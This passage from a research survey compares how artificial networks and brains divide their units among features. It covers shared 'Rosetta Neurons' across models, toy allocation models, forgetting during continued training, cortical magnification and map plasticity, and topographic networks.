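Here N is the average number of neurons in the two models, c is a constant, and the exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. An exponent below 1 means that R grows more slowly than N:

| Growth in neurons | Growth in Rosetta Neurons | Rosetta fraction compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 to 5 times | 32% to 50% |
| 50 times | 7 to 15 times | 14% to 31% |

The second row covers roughly the whole range of language models, from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The curves fit closely, with an R² of around 0.99, but each is based on only three to six model sizes.

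A larger network has more candidates for each match, so the count could rise by chance. Two controls make this unlikely. The few matches in untrained networks didn't increase steadily with size. The researchers also shuffled the activations of one trained model so that they no longer lined up with the same inputs, which left only about 20 to 100 matches, again without a clear trend.

Redundancy could also lower the fraction. If one network has five copies of a dog neuron and the other has one, at most one of the five can be matched. When Dravid and colleagues let a neuron have several close matches, they found more pairs but similar exponents, so small groups of copies probably don't explain the trend.

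DINOv3, a family of vision models, is an exception to the law, because its number of matches did not rise steadily with model size. Its training pushes some internal representations to keep statistics from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how its neurons divide up features.

### A budget for clean neurons

Dravid and colleagues explain the slow growth with a budget argument similar to that of Scherlis and colleagues. They assume that there are more features than neurons. How cleanly a feature's best neuron represents it is the feature's isolation:

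s = (variance caused by the feature) / (variance caused by everything else)

If dogs cause 75% of a neuron's variation and other things cause 25%, dogs have an isolation of 3. The model makes three further assumptions:

- The feature with rank r has an importance proportional to 1/r^β, where β is greater than 1.
- The benefit of isolating a feature is its importance × ln(1 + s). This treats the neuron as a noisy reading of the feature, so making a poor reading cleaner helps more than improving one that is already good.
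- The total isolation available is proportional to the number of neurons, because each neuron has a limited amount of variation.

The marginal return on isolation is importance/(1 + s). At the best division, it is the same for every feature that gets any isolation, which gives

s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to a cutoff rank r₀, and 0 for the rest. The total isolation is roughly proportional to r₀^β, so r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β).

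Suppose that β is 2 and two networks need an isolation of at least 3 for their neurons to match. Quadrupling the number of neurons then roughly doubles the cutoff:

| | Smaller network | Network with four times as many neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff rank r₀ | 100 | 200 |
| Features with a matching neuron | 50 | 100 |
| Isolation of feature 10 | 99 | 399 |
| Isolation of feature 50 | 3 | 15 |
| Isolation of feature 100 | 0 | 3 |
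| Isolation of feature 300 | 0 | 0 |

The number of matching neurons doubles, but their fraction halves. Features that already had a clean neuron get a cleaner one, while a growing number of features beyond the cutoff have to share the remaining neurons. Dravid and colleagues call this widening separation the Neuron Polarization Effect.

The power law is weak evidence for the model. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β from 2 down to about 1.4, but the researchers didn't measure β separately. When they built artificial networks with the predicted isolation, they recovered the expected exponents. This shows that the matching procedure finds well-isolated features, but not that training produces this division in real networks. Polarization is a more useful test because it concerns something other than the number of matches.

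### Testing whether shared neurons become cleaner

Nobody can measure isolation directly in a real network, so Dravid and colleagues used a different substitute for each kind of model.

For each neuron in the language models, they measured the similarity between the direction it adds to the residual stream and the direction of every token in the vocabulary. They then calculated the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of these similarities, which is near 0 if they follow a bell curve and high if the neuron strongly favours a few tokens. The average excess kurtosis of Rosetta Neurons rose with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, while that of other neurons stayed near 0. However, a neuron that mainly affects later neurons could also score near 0, even if it has one clear meaning.

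For each neuron in the vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated the neuron and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. As model size increased, GPT-5.4 found such a feature for a larger fraction of Rosetta Neurons and a smaller fraction of other neurons. To check its judgments, the researchers asked it to predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

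Rosetta Neurons also became more specialised. For each one, the researchers took the 20 passages that activated it most and divided the share that were code, mathematics or another kind of text by that kind's share of all the text. Code made up about 12% of the tokens, so if 24% of the top passages were code, its ratio would be 2. The ratios for code and mathematics rose with model size in Pythia and Qwen2.5, while those for general prose and conversation fell in Pythia. All the Pythia models had the same training data, so the larger ones had not seen more code. Neurons without a match showed no such shift.

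A larger model can have more neurons for prose even if they make up a smaller share of its Rosetta Neurons. If 40% of a model's 1,000 Rosetta Neurons respond mainly to prose, that is 400 neurons. In a model with 4,000, a 30% share would be 1,200.

One case study tested how specialised a single neuron can be. Dravid and colleagues chose a Rosetta Neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responded to JavaScript, along with an unmatched JavaScript neuron from the same layer. They used each to pick JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages, keeping the functions with the highest average activation. They then trained GPT-2 XL further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript code:

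| Method of selection | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta Neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| Correct labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

F1 combines the fraction of selected functions that are JavaScript with the fraction of JavaScript functions that were selected. Selection using the Rosetta Neuron was almost perfect, while selection using the unmatched neuron also included a lot of PHP. The researchers chose both neurons before the test, using other text, but they picked the Rosetta Neuron that responded most strongly to JavaScript, so the result doesn't show how selective a typical Rosetta Neuron is.

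### Can most neurons still have one job?

These findings seem to conflict with Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. If most neurons in a large model have no match in other models, and neurons without a match tend to be mixtures, most poles shouldn't have one main job. Several differences between the studies could reduce the conflict.

A neuron can have one clear meaning without having a match in another network. One network might divide cars by shape and another by age, so each would have clear car neurons with no close counterpart in the other. The lack of a match is therefore weak evidence that a neuron mixes several meanings.

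Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately also matters. For example, a neuron in one network might be positive for dogs and negative for cars, while a neuron in another is positive for dogs and negative for trees. If the three concepts are equally rare and cause equally strong activations, the neurons' correlation is only about 0.5, even though each pole responds to a single concept. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) likewise describes a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. But combining poles can't explain the results for older families such as OPT, whose ReLU neurons have no negative pole.

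Cammarata also judged neurons mainly by their strong activations, whereas the matching procedure includes weak ones, which may be more mixed. This difference wouldn't explain the vision results, because GPT-5.4 was also given only the images that caused the strongest activations.

Even within one network, the measured share of specialised neurons can depend on which neurons are counted. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) studied MLPs whose inputs fall into clusters. In one setup, about 249 of 4,096 neurons accounted for 99.9% of the total importance. About 58% of those specialised in one cluster, and about 72% of the specialised neurons were mainly active for that cluster. The neurons that met both criteria, roughly 100, made up 41% of the important neurons but only 2.5% of all neurons.

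Differences between models could come from architecture as well as size. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are less polysemantic than those in ordinary models, and that the difference grows when each token goes to a smaller fraction of the experts. This can't explain the 90% figure, since Qwen3-32B is an ordinary model.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE entries. This supports using neurons as units of analysis, but a computation could involve few neurons even if each neuron serves several functions.

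Running both tests on the same model would be the most direct way to settle the question. Researchers could look for matches for the neurons in Qwen3-32B, then check how many of the unmatched poles have one main job. If nearly all of them did, the lack of a match would be weak evidence that a neuron is a mixture.

### Why small networks miss rare tasks

Both the allocation model and the shift towards code suggest that larger networks make room for things that matter less often. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied how this happens during training, starting with a small linear network that learns several tasks at once. Each task needs several features, and each feature has a utility:

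utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature contributes to it

A layer of N units does best if it keeps the N features with the highest utility. Suppose that one task makes up 95% of the training data and another makes up 5%, and that the features of each contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05. The best division is:

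| Units in the layer | Features of the common task | Features of the rare task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 |

The network with four units could represent the rare task's most important feature, but it does better by using its last unit for a minor detail of the common task. Complex tasks are at a similar disadvantage because their contributions are spread over many features. As in the toy model without a ReLU, a feature below the cutoff is not represented.

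More training doesn't enable the small network to learn the rare task. Each time the rare task appears, the network starts to learn it, but updates from the common task then overwrite what it has learned. A wider network can represent nearly everything the common task needs, so it makes few errors on that task and the resulting updates are weak. It therefore retains part of what it learned about the rare task until that task next appears.

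Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps, then showing enough examples at once to keep its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little each time and forgot it before the next batch, while wide networks kept more of it and gradually learned the task.

They then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, adding two artificial tasks unlikely to appear in that text: comparing tokens according to a hidden order, and modular addition. The frequency of task examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies and could answer examples they hadn't seen, so they had not just memorised the answers. Their activations also contained more of the features that the tasks require.

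In larger models, ordinary text interfered less with learning in the neurons most involved in the comparison task. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the update from ordinary text and the update that would best teach the task. The similarity averaged 0.10 in the model with 20 million parameters, where it varied widely between batches, and almost exactly 0 in the model with 1 billion parameters.

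Huang and colleagues present this as a partial explanation of why size helps. Larger models can also represent more and learn faster from the same data, and the experiments didn't include models above 4 billion parameters. Still, a concept missing from a small model's map may have been too rare in the training data rather than impossible for the model to represent. In that case, raising the concept's frequency in the data might be cheaper than training a larger model.

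### How further training changes old features

Networks often forget an old task when they train on a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe it as a change in the directions of individual features. A direction can rotate, which may make it overlap with others, or it can shrink, which they call fading. Even if a feature keeps all its capacity, later layers may still read the old direction and get the wrong signal.

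For example, suppose a layer with two units represents cats along one axis and dogs along the other, and the next layer detects dogs by reading the second unit:

| Change | Cat direction | Dog direction | Dog capacity | Dog readout for a dog | Dog readout for a cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog direction rotates towards cat | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 2/3 | 0.71 | 0 |
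| Dog direction fades | (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both directions rotate by 90° | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the layer still represents both animals perfectly, but the old dog readout now responds to cats. Retraining the readout would fix this, but it can't fully repair a loss of capacity, because the overlapping signals are already mixed when they reach the next layer. The third row shows that measuring capacity alone can miss fading, since shrinking a direction lowers its capacity only if it overlaps with others. Researchers therefore need to track each direction's length as well.

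Masip and colleagues used a toy model to work out which features are at risk. When the network trains on a new task, the direction wᵢ of feature i changes at each step by

−η × (g₁cᵢ₁ + g₂cᵢ₂ + g₃cᵢ₃ + … − bᵢ) × r

Here η is the step size and r is the list of weights the new task applies to the layer. The number gⱼ is how strongly r weights feature j, cᵢⱼ is how much features i and j are active together in the new data, and bᵢ is how well feature i predicts the new answers.

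If dogs never appear in the new data, every cᵢⱼ and bᵢ for the dog feature is 0, so its direction doesn't change, though weight decay can still weaken it. If dogs do appear but don't help with the new task, bᵢ is 0 and training tends to move the dog direction until it no longer affects the new readout. This helps explain why two tasks that share features but use them differently can interfere more than tasks that are very similar or completely different.

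In experiments with the toy model, forgetting increased when more readouts used the layer, because fewer directions were at right angles to all of them. It also increased with depth. With several layers, even tasks that shared no features caused some forgetting.

To study a real network, Masip and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 in five stages, with two new categories at each stage and a separate output for each pair. They tracked its features with a *crosscoder*, a kind of SAE trained on several networks at once. A crosscoder has one list of feature activations shared by all the networks but a separate set of feature directions for each network, so researchers can see how a feature's direction changes from one stage to the next.

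Accuracy on old categories fell and their most important directions got shorter, while overlap changed little. To check whether accuracy fell only because the old outputs no longer matched the features, the researchers built new outputs from the features' current directions. Accuracy recovered for the first pair of categories but hardly at all for the others, so the shortening seemed to be the main cause.

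Masip and colleagues call these results preliminary. The experiment was small, and a crosscoder can split or absorb features like other SAEs. The pattern also depended on the setup, since features overlapped more when all the categories shared one set of outputs. With separate outputs, the two earlier layers they examined gained capacity while the later layer's features faded, so a map of the later layer alone would have shown only part of the change.

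## How brains allocate cortex, and how much of it evolution sets

In much of the brain, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points on the skin or in the visual field. This layout is a *topographic map*, and the simplest measure of a body part's share is its area on the map. Researchers have four main ways to draw one:

- They can stimulate the cortex with a current, as Penfield did.
- They can compare the location of brain damage with what the patient has lost. Horton and Hoyt (1991), in *Anatomy of Primary Visual Cortex*, trace the study of the human visual map to Inouye, an ophthalmologist who treated soldiers wounded in the Russo-Japanese War. He compared their blind areas with the paths of the bullets through their brains.
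- They can record from neurons with fine electrodes and find each neuron's *receptive field*, the patch of skin or visual field that makes it respond.
- They can use functional MRI (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. It covers the whole brain without surgery, but each measurement averages over a very large number of neurons.

### Magnification in the visual cortex

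*Cortical magnification* is the amount of cortex that serves one unit of the sensed world. The best-studied example is V1, the primary visual cortex, where magnification depends mainly on eccentricity, the angle between a point and the centre of gaze. Himmelberg, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking the V1 map*, measured it in 40 people:

1. Use fMRI to find which part of the visual field each point in V1 responds to.
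2. Divide the visual field into 128 segments, each 1° deep and covering one sixteenth of a circle.
3. Divide the area of cortex that serves each segment by the segment's area in the visual field.
4. Take the square root, which converts square millimetres per square degree into millimetres per degree.

For example, the segment centred at 5° has an area of about 1.96 square degrees. If 18 mm² of cortex serves it, its magnification is 18/1.96, or 9.2 mm² per square degree. The square root is about 3 mm per degree.

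The most widely used formula comes from Horton and Hoyt. Their paper *The representation of the visual field in human striate cortex* (1991) compared MRI scans of patients with brain damage to the patients' blind areas, and found that an earlier map had given central vision too little cortex. In millimetres per degree, at an eccentricity of E degrees, the formula is

M = 17.3/(E + 0.75)

Himmelberg and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to their own data and got 17.9 and 1.2 in place of 17.3 and 0.75. The two versions give these magnifications:

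| Eccentricity | Horton and Hoyt | Himmelberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 23.1 | 14.9 |
| 2° | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| 5° | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 10° | 1.6 | 1.6 |

They agree closely except at the centre of gaze. Himmelberg and colleagues' segments started at about 1.5°, so their value at 0° is an extrapolation. Measuring near the centre is difficult because small errors in position matter more there, so *Comparing retinotopic maps of children and adults reveals a late-stage change* left out the central 1°.

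To turn magnification into shares, we can divide half of the visual field into thin half-rings. A half-ring at eccentricity E has an area of πE times its width, and multiplying this by M² gives the cortex that serves it. Adding up all the half-rings out to E gives an area, in square millimetres, of

300π × [ln((E + 0.75)/0.75) − E/(E + 0.75)]

About 1,800 mm² of V1 represents the visual field out to 12°, and about 3,600 mm² represents it out to 90°. Half of V1 therefore serves the central 12°, which Himmelberg and colleagues calculate is less than 2% of the visual field. The share for the central 1° is sensitive to uncertainty at the centre. It is about 7% with Horton and Hoyt's numbers and 4.5% with the newer ones.

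The formula also treats every direction from the centre of gaze alike, but V1 doesn't. *Cortical magnification in human visual cortex parallels task performance* (Benson, Kupers and colleagues, 2021) examined maps from 163 people. V1 had about 80% more cortex for the area within 10° of the horizontal line through the centre of gaze than for the area within 10° of the vertical line. It also had about 80% more for the part of the vertical area below the centre than for the part above. People's ability to see fine detail varies around the visual field in nearly the same way, although the vision and cortex measurements came from different groups of people.

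### Revising Penfield's motor map

Penfield's map of the motor cortex has needed larger corrections. Gordon and colleagues found planning regions between the areas that control the feet, hands and mouth. For a recent preprint, *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network*, Sadiq and Waugh (2026) scanned people while they saw a cue to move and then while they moved. Activity in these regions was 3.4 times as strong during the cue as during the movement, which fits a role in preparation.

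Some clinical evidence also suggests that these regions are distinct from their neighbours. *A generalized epilepsy network derived from brain abnormalities and deep brain stimulation* found that a brain network linked to generalised epilepsy lines up better with these regions than with the leg, hand and mouth areas.

Counting all the cortex between the foot and mouth areas as the hand's overstates the hand's share, because some of that cortex does something else.

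### The star-nosed mole

The simplest explanation for magnification is that each part of a sensory surface gets cortex in proportion to its number of nerve fibres. This is true of a mouse's whiskers but not of the star-nosed mole, which has 11 fleshy, touch-sensitive rays around each nostril. The mole searches for food with these rays, and when one touches something interesting, the mole moves them so that the 11th ray can examine it.

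Ray 11 is small and has few touch organs, according to *Behavioral pieces of neuroethological puzzles*, but it has the largest area of cortex. Catania, Leitch and Gauthier (2011), in *A Star in the Brainstem Reveals the First Step of Cortical Magnification*, looked for where this extra space first appears. They measured the map of the star in the brainstem, the first relay on the way to the cortex, and compared it with earlier fibre counts and cortical maps:

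| | Share belonging to ray 11 | Space per fibre, relative to the average for the other rays |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve fibres | 11% | – |
| Brainstem map | 14% | 1.3 |
| Cortical map | 25% | 2.7 |

Across all 11 rays, the number of fibres had a correlation of 0.84 with the volume of the brainstem map but only 0.29 with the area of cortex, so most of the extra magnification arises after the brainstem. The measurements came from different moles, because researchers can't usually get all of them from one animal.

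Cortical area follows behaviour more closely. *Behavioral pieces of neuroethological puzzles* reports that each ray's cortical area is nearly proportional to how often the ray touches objects the mole is exploring. This resembles the efficient-coding idea that common inputs should get more resources. *Expansion and contraction of resource allocation in sensory bottlenecks* uses the mole to test a model that combines the density of touch receptors with how often they are active.

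*A somatosensory fovea in the fingertips of the Surinam toad* reports a 4.3-fold magnification in the toad's midbrain. It suggests that three- to fivefold might be a good compromise in many species, since more space for one body part leaves less for others, but calls this speculative. The paper also puts the mole's magnification at three- to fourfold, higher than the 2.7 in the table, so comparisons between species depend on how researchers calculate magnification.

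The match with behaviour doesn't show that use causes the magnification. Catania and colleagues point out that ray 11 also develops first in the embryo, so its fibres could have a head start in taking up space at each relay. Evolution could have favoured this early growth because moles rely on the ray. Evolution, development and use would then all lead to a large area for ray 11, and a map of an adult mole couldn't separate their effects.

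### Evolved sense organs and wiring

Much of V1's layout comes from the retina. Ganglion cells, which carry signals from the retina to the brain, are most densely packed near the centre of gaze. Himmelberg and colleagues calculated that the number of ganglion cells per millimetre of V1 is roughly constant between 2° and 9° from the centre of gaze. They suggest that, over this range, V1 inherits most of its decline in magnification from the retina.

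Closer to the centre of the retina, the brain seems to add to the magnification the retina provides. Catania and colleagues cite Azzopardi and Cowey's finding that ganglion cells from the centre of a primate's retina get three to six times as much cortex as those further out. *A simpler primate brain* describes a similar excess in marmosets. The human data leave out the very centre, so they don't necessarily conflict with these findings.

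The brain also amplifies the difference between the horizontal and vertical directions. Benson and colleagues report that the horizontal advantage is about 20% for the density of cones (the cells that detect light in daytime vision), up to 40% for the main type of ganglion cell, and 60–80% for the visual cortex.

Twins provide some evidence about genes. In Benson and colleagues' sample, the area of V1 had a correlation of 0.90 between identical twins and 0.71 between fraternal twins. A standard rough estimate of heritability, the fraction of the differences between people that genes account for, is twice the gap between the two correlations:

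2 × (0.90 − 0.71) = 0.38

This estimate is very uncertain. The reported ranges were 0.88–0.93 for identical twins and 0.57–0.81 for fraternal twins, and their extremes give estimates from 0.14 to 0.72. The estimate also assumes that identical and fraternal twins share their environments to the same degree.

Even a precise heritability estimate wouldn't show how much of the map evolution sets, because heritability measures how much genes explain the differences between people, and evolution also shapes what everyone has in common. If evolution had given everyone exactly the same magnification at the centre of gaze, there would be no differences for genes to explain.

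### Development

Researchers can separate wiring from early experience by changing the input to a young brain. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reviews experiments in which researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the hearing pathway. The auditory cortex then developed patches of neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, as V1 normally does. A trained ferret could still detect sounds after researchers destroyed this cortex, but it was much worse at detecting light on the affected side. So incoming signals can strongly influence what an area of cortex represents. But the rerouting required surgery at birth, and Makin and Krakauer note that the ferrets only had to detect light, so the test didn't show that they used the new map of angles.

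Hubel and Wiesel made a less drastic change to the input by closing one eye of newborn kittens for several months. Afterwards, the vast majority of V1 neurons they tested responded only to the eye that had stayed open. Closing an adult cat's eye had far less effect. Makin and Krakauer accept that the young brain is more changeable, but point out that most of these neurons normally respond to both eyes. On their account, the open eye's existing connections became stronger, so the neurons didn't acquire a new kind of input.

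Studies of deaf cats suggest another limit. Researchers cooled parts of the auditory cortex to disable them temporarily. Cooling an area that normally helps cats locate sounds made deaf cats worse at locating things by sight, but it didn't affect the vision of hearing cats. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on the vision of deaf cats. The area that took on a visual role already contains some neurons that respond to visual stimuli in hearing cats.

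### Changed input in adults

The classic evidence that adult maps can change comes from monkeys. Merzenich, Nelson and colleagues (1984), in *Somatosensory Cortical Map Changes Following Digit Amputation in Adult Monkeys*, recorded from hundreds of points in the touch cortex of owl monkeys. In one monkey, they mapped the hand, amputated the middle finger and mapped the hand again 62 days later:

| Finger | Area before | Area after |
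|---|---|---|
| Thumb | 0.71 mm² | 0.74 mm² |
| Index | 1.02 mm² | 1.84 mm² |
| Middle | 1.26 mm² | – |
| Ring | 0.99 mm² | 1.63 mm² |

At all 42 points that Merzenich and colleagues tested in the missing finger's former area, neurons now responded to touch on the neighbouring fingers, the palm or the stump. As the neighbouring fingers' areas grew, the receptive fields in them shrank, so the map represented those fingers in finer detail. The researchers suggested that this could explain why people with amputations become more sensitive to touch on the stump.

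The change was mostly limited to cortex within 0.5 to 0.7 mm of the original borders of the missing finger's area. In monkeys that had lost two fingers, part of the cortex didn't respond to touch.

Later work by Pons and colleagues seemed to remove this limit. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training*, co-written by a researcher involved in that work, reports that in monkeys that had lost all feeling in one arm, the arm's entire cortical area, 10 to 14 mm across, responded to touch on the face. Many researchers came to think that when people lose an arm, the face similarly takes over the hand's cortex.

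### Scans before and after amputation

Most human studies compared people who had lost an arm with other people, so they couldn't show what an individual's map had looked like before the amputation. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults twice each before a planned arm amputation and again for up to five years afterwards.

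In the scanner, the participants moved individual fingers, their lips and their toes. After the amputation, they tried to move the fingers of their phantom hand, the missing hand they could still feel. Trying to move these fingers differed from imagining a movement because muscles in the remaining part of the arm contracted and the brain's touch and movement areas became active.

The hand's map hardly changed. Each finger's pattern of activity six months after the operation correlated at 0.68 to 0.91 with its pattern before, within the range for 16 people without amputations. Schone and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify fingers from the earlier scans and tested it on the later ones. On the last scans, the classifier was right about 90% of the time for two participants and 67% for the third, who had poor control of the hand even before the operation. All three results were better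 than chance, though there were signs that the fingers had become slightly harder to tell apart.

The lips didn't expand into the hand's area either. The results looked similar in 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier. Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues (2016), in *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand*, had already found maps of individual missing fingers decades after amputation.

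Schone and colleagues blame the earlier conclusions partly on "winner-takes-all" maps, which label each point by the body part that activates it most. Suppose a point has a response of 10 to the hand and 2 to the lips, so the map labels it "hand". After the hand is amputated, researchers can't touch it, and the strongest response they can measure is the 2 for the lips. The label changes to "lips", although the point's response to the lips hasn't changed. Monkeys can't report a phantom hand or follow instructions to move one, so researchers could easily miss that the hand's map was still there.

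This can't fully explain the results of Merzenich and colleagues. Before the amputation, a light touch on one finger rarely activated neurons in another finger's area, so responses to touch on the neighbouring fingers must have become stronger. A change spanning half a millimetre would also be hard to see with fMRI. And because the human participants were trying to move, commands from elsewhere in the brain may have activated the hand's map without any touch signals. The map could still respond to those commands even if some of its neurons had begun to respond to touch elsewhere on the body.

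### What is agreed and what is disputed

Researchers on both sides agree that experience strengthens and weakens connections in the cortex, more easily early in life, and that the basic order of the body map is similar in everyone. Makin and Krakauer argue that this order is largely in place by birth.

The dispute is about large changes. Makin and Krakauer reserve the word "reorganisation" for cases where an area receives a new input, performs a new computation on it, and thereby affects behaviour. They argue that this doesn't happen naturally at any age, and that apparent examples come from the strengthening of existing connections. In one experiment they describe, researchers destroyed the patch of a mouse's cortex that serves one whisker. The surrounding cortex didn't gain neurons that responded to that whisker. The neurons there that already responded to it did so more strongly, but only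 if researchers also plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on that one.

Other researchers think an old map can survive while new responses develop alongside it. Schone and colleagues acknowledge that studies have found remapping in children with amputations, so their conclusion applies only to adults. Makin also co-wrote both human amputation studies above, so results from unrelated groups would strengthen the case for stability.

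Surgery that changes how a muscle is used may provide a counterexample. *Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics* studied people with paralysis who had an elbow muscle surgically attached to the hand so that they could grip. Over several months, the muscle's location in the motor map moved from the elbow area towards the hand area. The study had few patients, and its authors call the result only an indication.

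Nobody has measured what fraction of a cortical map comes from evolution, and a single figure may not make sense, because experience acts on wiring that evolution has shaped. The sizes of known effects still give a rough idea of evolution's influence. In human V1, a square degree of the visual field 2° from the centre of gaze gets about ten times as much cortex as one at 9°, a difference that largely follows the layout of the retina. In the owl monkey, the cortical areas for neighbouring fingers grew after the loss of a finger, but they less than doubled in size.

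## How learned layouts differ from biological ones

A cortical map represents each body part or patch of the visual field in an area whose size and location are both meaningful, whereas in most artificial networks only the size of a representation is meaningful.

### Shares without places

In a fully connected layer, every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. If we reorder the units in a layer and move their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the next layer adds the same terms in a different order, so their sum stays the same. For example, three units with activations of 2, 0 and 5 and outgoing weights of 1, 4 and −1 contribute 2 + 0 − 5 = −3. If we reorder the units so that their activations are 5, 2 and 0, they contribute −5 + 2 + 0 = −3.

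A layer of 100 units has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, and the network computes the same function with all of them as long as each unit keeps its connections. Reordering also leaves every share, correlation and dimension count unchanged. Truong and Hasson (2025) note in *Weight-similarity Topographic Networks Improve Retinotopy and Noise Robustness* that typical deep networks have no spatial organisation and no concept of adjacent units, so dog units appear side by side in a diagram of such a layer only because someone drew them that way.

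Position matters in the cortex because its connections are physical. Suppose 100 neurons form a chain, each connected to the next. If they lie in order along a line, the 99 connections have a total length of 99 steps. In a random order, the chain does the same job, but the average connection is about 34 steps long and the total is about 3,300. A computer needs the same memory to store the weights in either order.

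### Why convolutional networks have no magnified centre

Each unit in a convolutional network has a position, because it responds to a particular patch of the image. But the network applies the same filters to every patch, a design known as weight sharing. A layer with 64 filters therefore has 64 units at every position, whether at the centre of the image or near the edge. Training can change what the filters detect, but it can't give positions at the centre more units than positions near the edge. A later layer without weight sharing can still rely more on some positions than on others.

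Researchers can build a magnified centre into a network by hand. In *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023) divided a layer's input into rings that get wider towards the edge, then stretched the rings into a rectangular grid. If there are four rings, with outer edges 2, 6, 14 and 30 pixels from the centre, each fills a quarter of the new grid, although the innermost covers only 0.4% of the original area. They report that this magnification helped their network match V1 activity. Because the network didn't learn the magnification, the result doesn't show whether training would produce such a layout.

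### Letting each position learn its own features

Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, removed weight sharing. Their all-topographic neural networks (All-TNNs) have six layers, each arranged as a flat sheet. Every unit learns its own weights for a small patch of the layer below, and small groups of neighbouring units share the same patch. Training minimises

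loss = classification error + α × (average difference between neighbours' weights)

The second term encourages smoothness, so a larger α makes neighbouring units more alike. Lu and colleagues trained All-TNNs on 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. They compared these networks with convolutional networks and with locally connected networks, which are All-TNNs with α set to 0.

In the first layer of the All-TNNs, the preferred edge angle changed gradually across the sheet, as it does in V1. The last layer had clusters of units that responded to faces, places or tools. In the locally connected networks, units with different preferences were intermixed. Untrained All-TNNs had no such maps either, so in this model the layout required both experience and the pressure towards smoothness. The layout also came with lower accuracy. With α at 10, All-TNNs classified 36% of new images correctly,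 compared with 37% for locally connected networks and 43% for convolutional ones.

Smooth maps are fairly weak evidence of similarity to the brain, because the training loss directly rewards them. The difference between the centre and the edge is more informative. Near the centre of the sheet, neighbouring units preferred many different angles, while those near the edge tended to prefer the same one. Nothing in the design favoured the centre, since the smoothness term treats opposite edges of the sheet as neighbours. When Lu and colleagues moved every training image 30 pixels down and to the right, a fifth of its width, the varied region moved too, so its location depended on where the images contained useful information.

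### A richer centre without more units

An All-TNN has the same magnification everywhere, measured in units per degree of the image, but its units are more varied at the centre and more redundant at the edge. For example, each patch might have 64 units, which vary in 30 independent ways at the centre and five at the edge. A central patch would then have as many units as one at the edge, but six times as many dimensions.

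To test whether the varied units matter more, Lu and colleagues removed units from either the most varied or the most uniform regions. The first version of the study, a preprint by Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023) with almost the same title, removed half of the units. The published version removed a quarter:

| Version | Units removed | Accuracy kept after removing varied regions | Accuracy kept after removing uniform regions |
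|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 50% | 58% | 91% |
| Published (α = 10) | 25% | 28% | 81% |

In both versions, losing varied regions did much more harm. The smaller lesion also did more damage than the larger one, probably because the networks differed. For example, those in the preprint were trained with dropout, which can make a network more robust to losing units.

In the network trained on shifted images, the varied region was no longer at the centre. Removing the varied regions cut its accuracy from 25% to 3.5%, but removing the uniform ones cut it only to 22%. So the units' variety mattered, not just their distance from the edge. In the locally connected networks, however, variety was almost the same everywhere, and removing the slightly less varied regions did more harm.

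Removing the uniform regions leaves the remaining units denser in the part of the image that matters most. The preprint says the All-TNNs have cortical magnification, while the published version more cautiously calls the result "reminiscent" of it. Because the researchers created this difference in density by removing units, the experiment shows that a magnified layout would waste less, but not that training produces one.

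### Learning where to sample an image

A system that can move its sensor has another reason to have a detailed centre. Cheung, Weiss and Olshausen (2016), in *Emergence of foveal image sampling from learning to attend in visual scenes*, illustrate this with the human retina, which sends the brain about 300,000 distinct samples of an image. At the finest useful spacing, 120 samples per degree, these samples would cover a square less than 5° wide. Spread evenly over a field 150° wide, they would be about 0.27° apart, too coarse to read even the largest letters on an eye chart. The retina instead has a small, detailed centre, the fovea, which the eye points at whatever needs closer inspection.

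To see whether a network would learn the same solution, Cheung and colleagues gave it a sensor with 144 sampling windows, each with an adjustable position and width. The windows started as an even 12 by 12 grid. The network had to identify a handwritten digit hidden among fragments of other digits. It had four glimpses of each image and could move the whole sensor between them. Errors counted after every glimpse during training, which rewarded finding the digit quickly.

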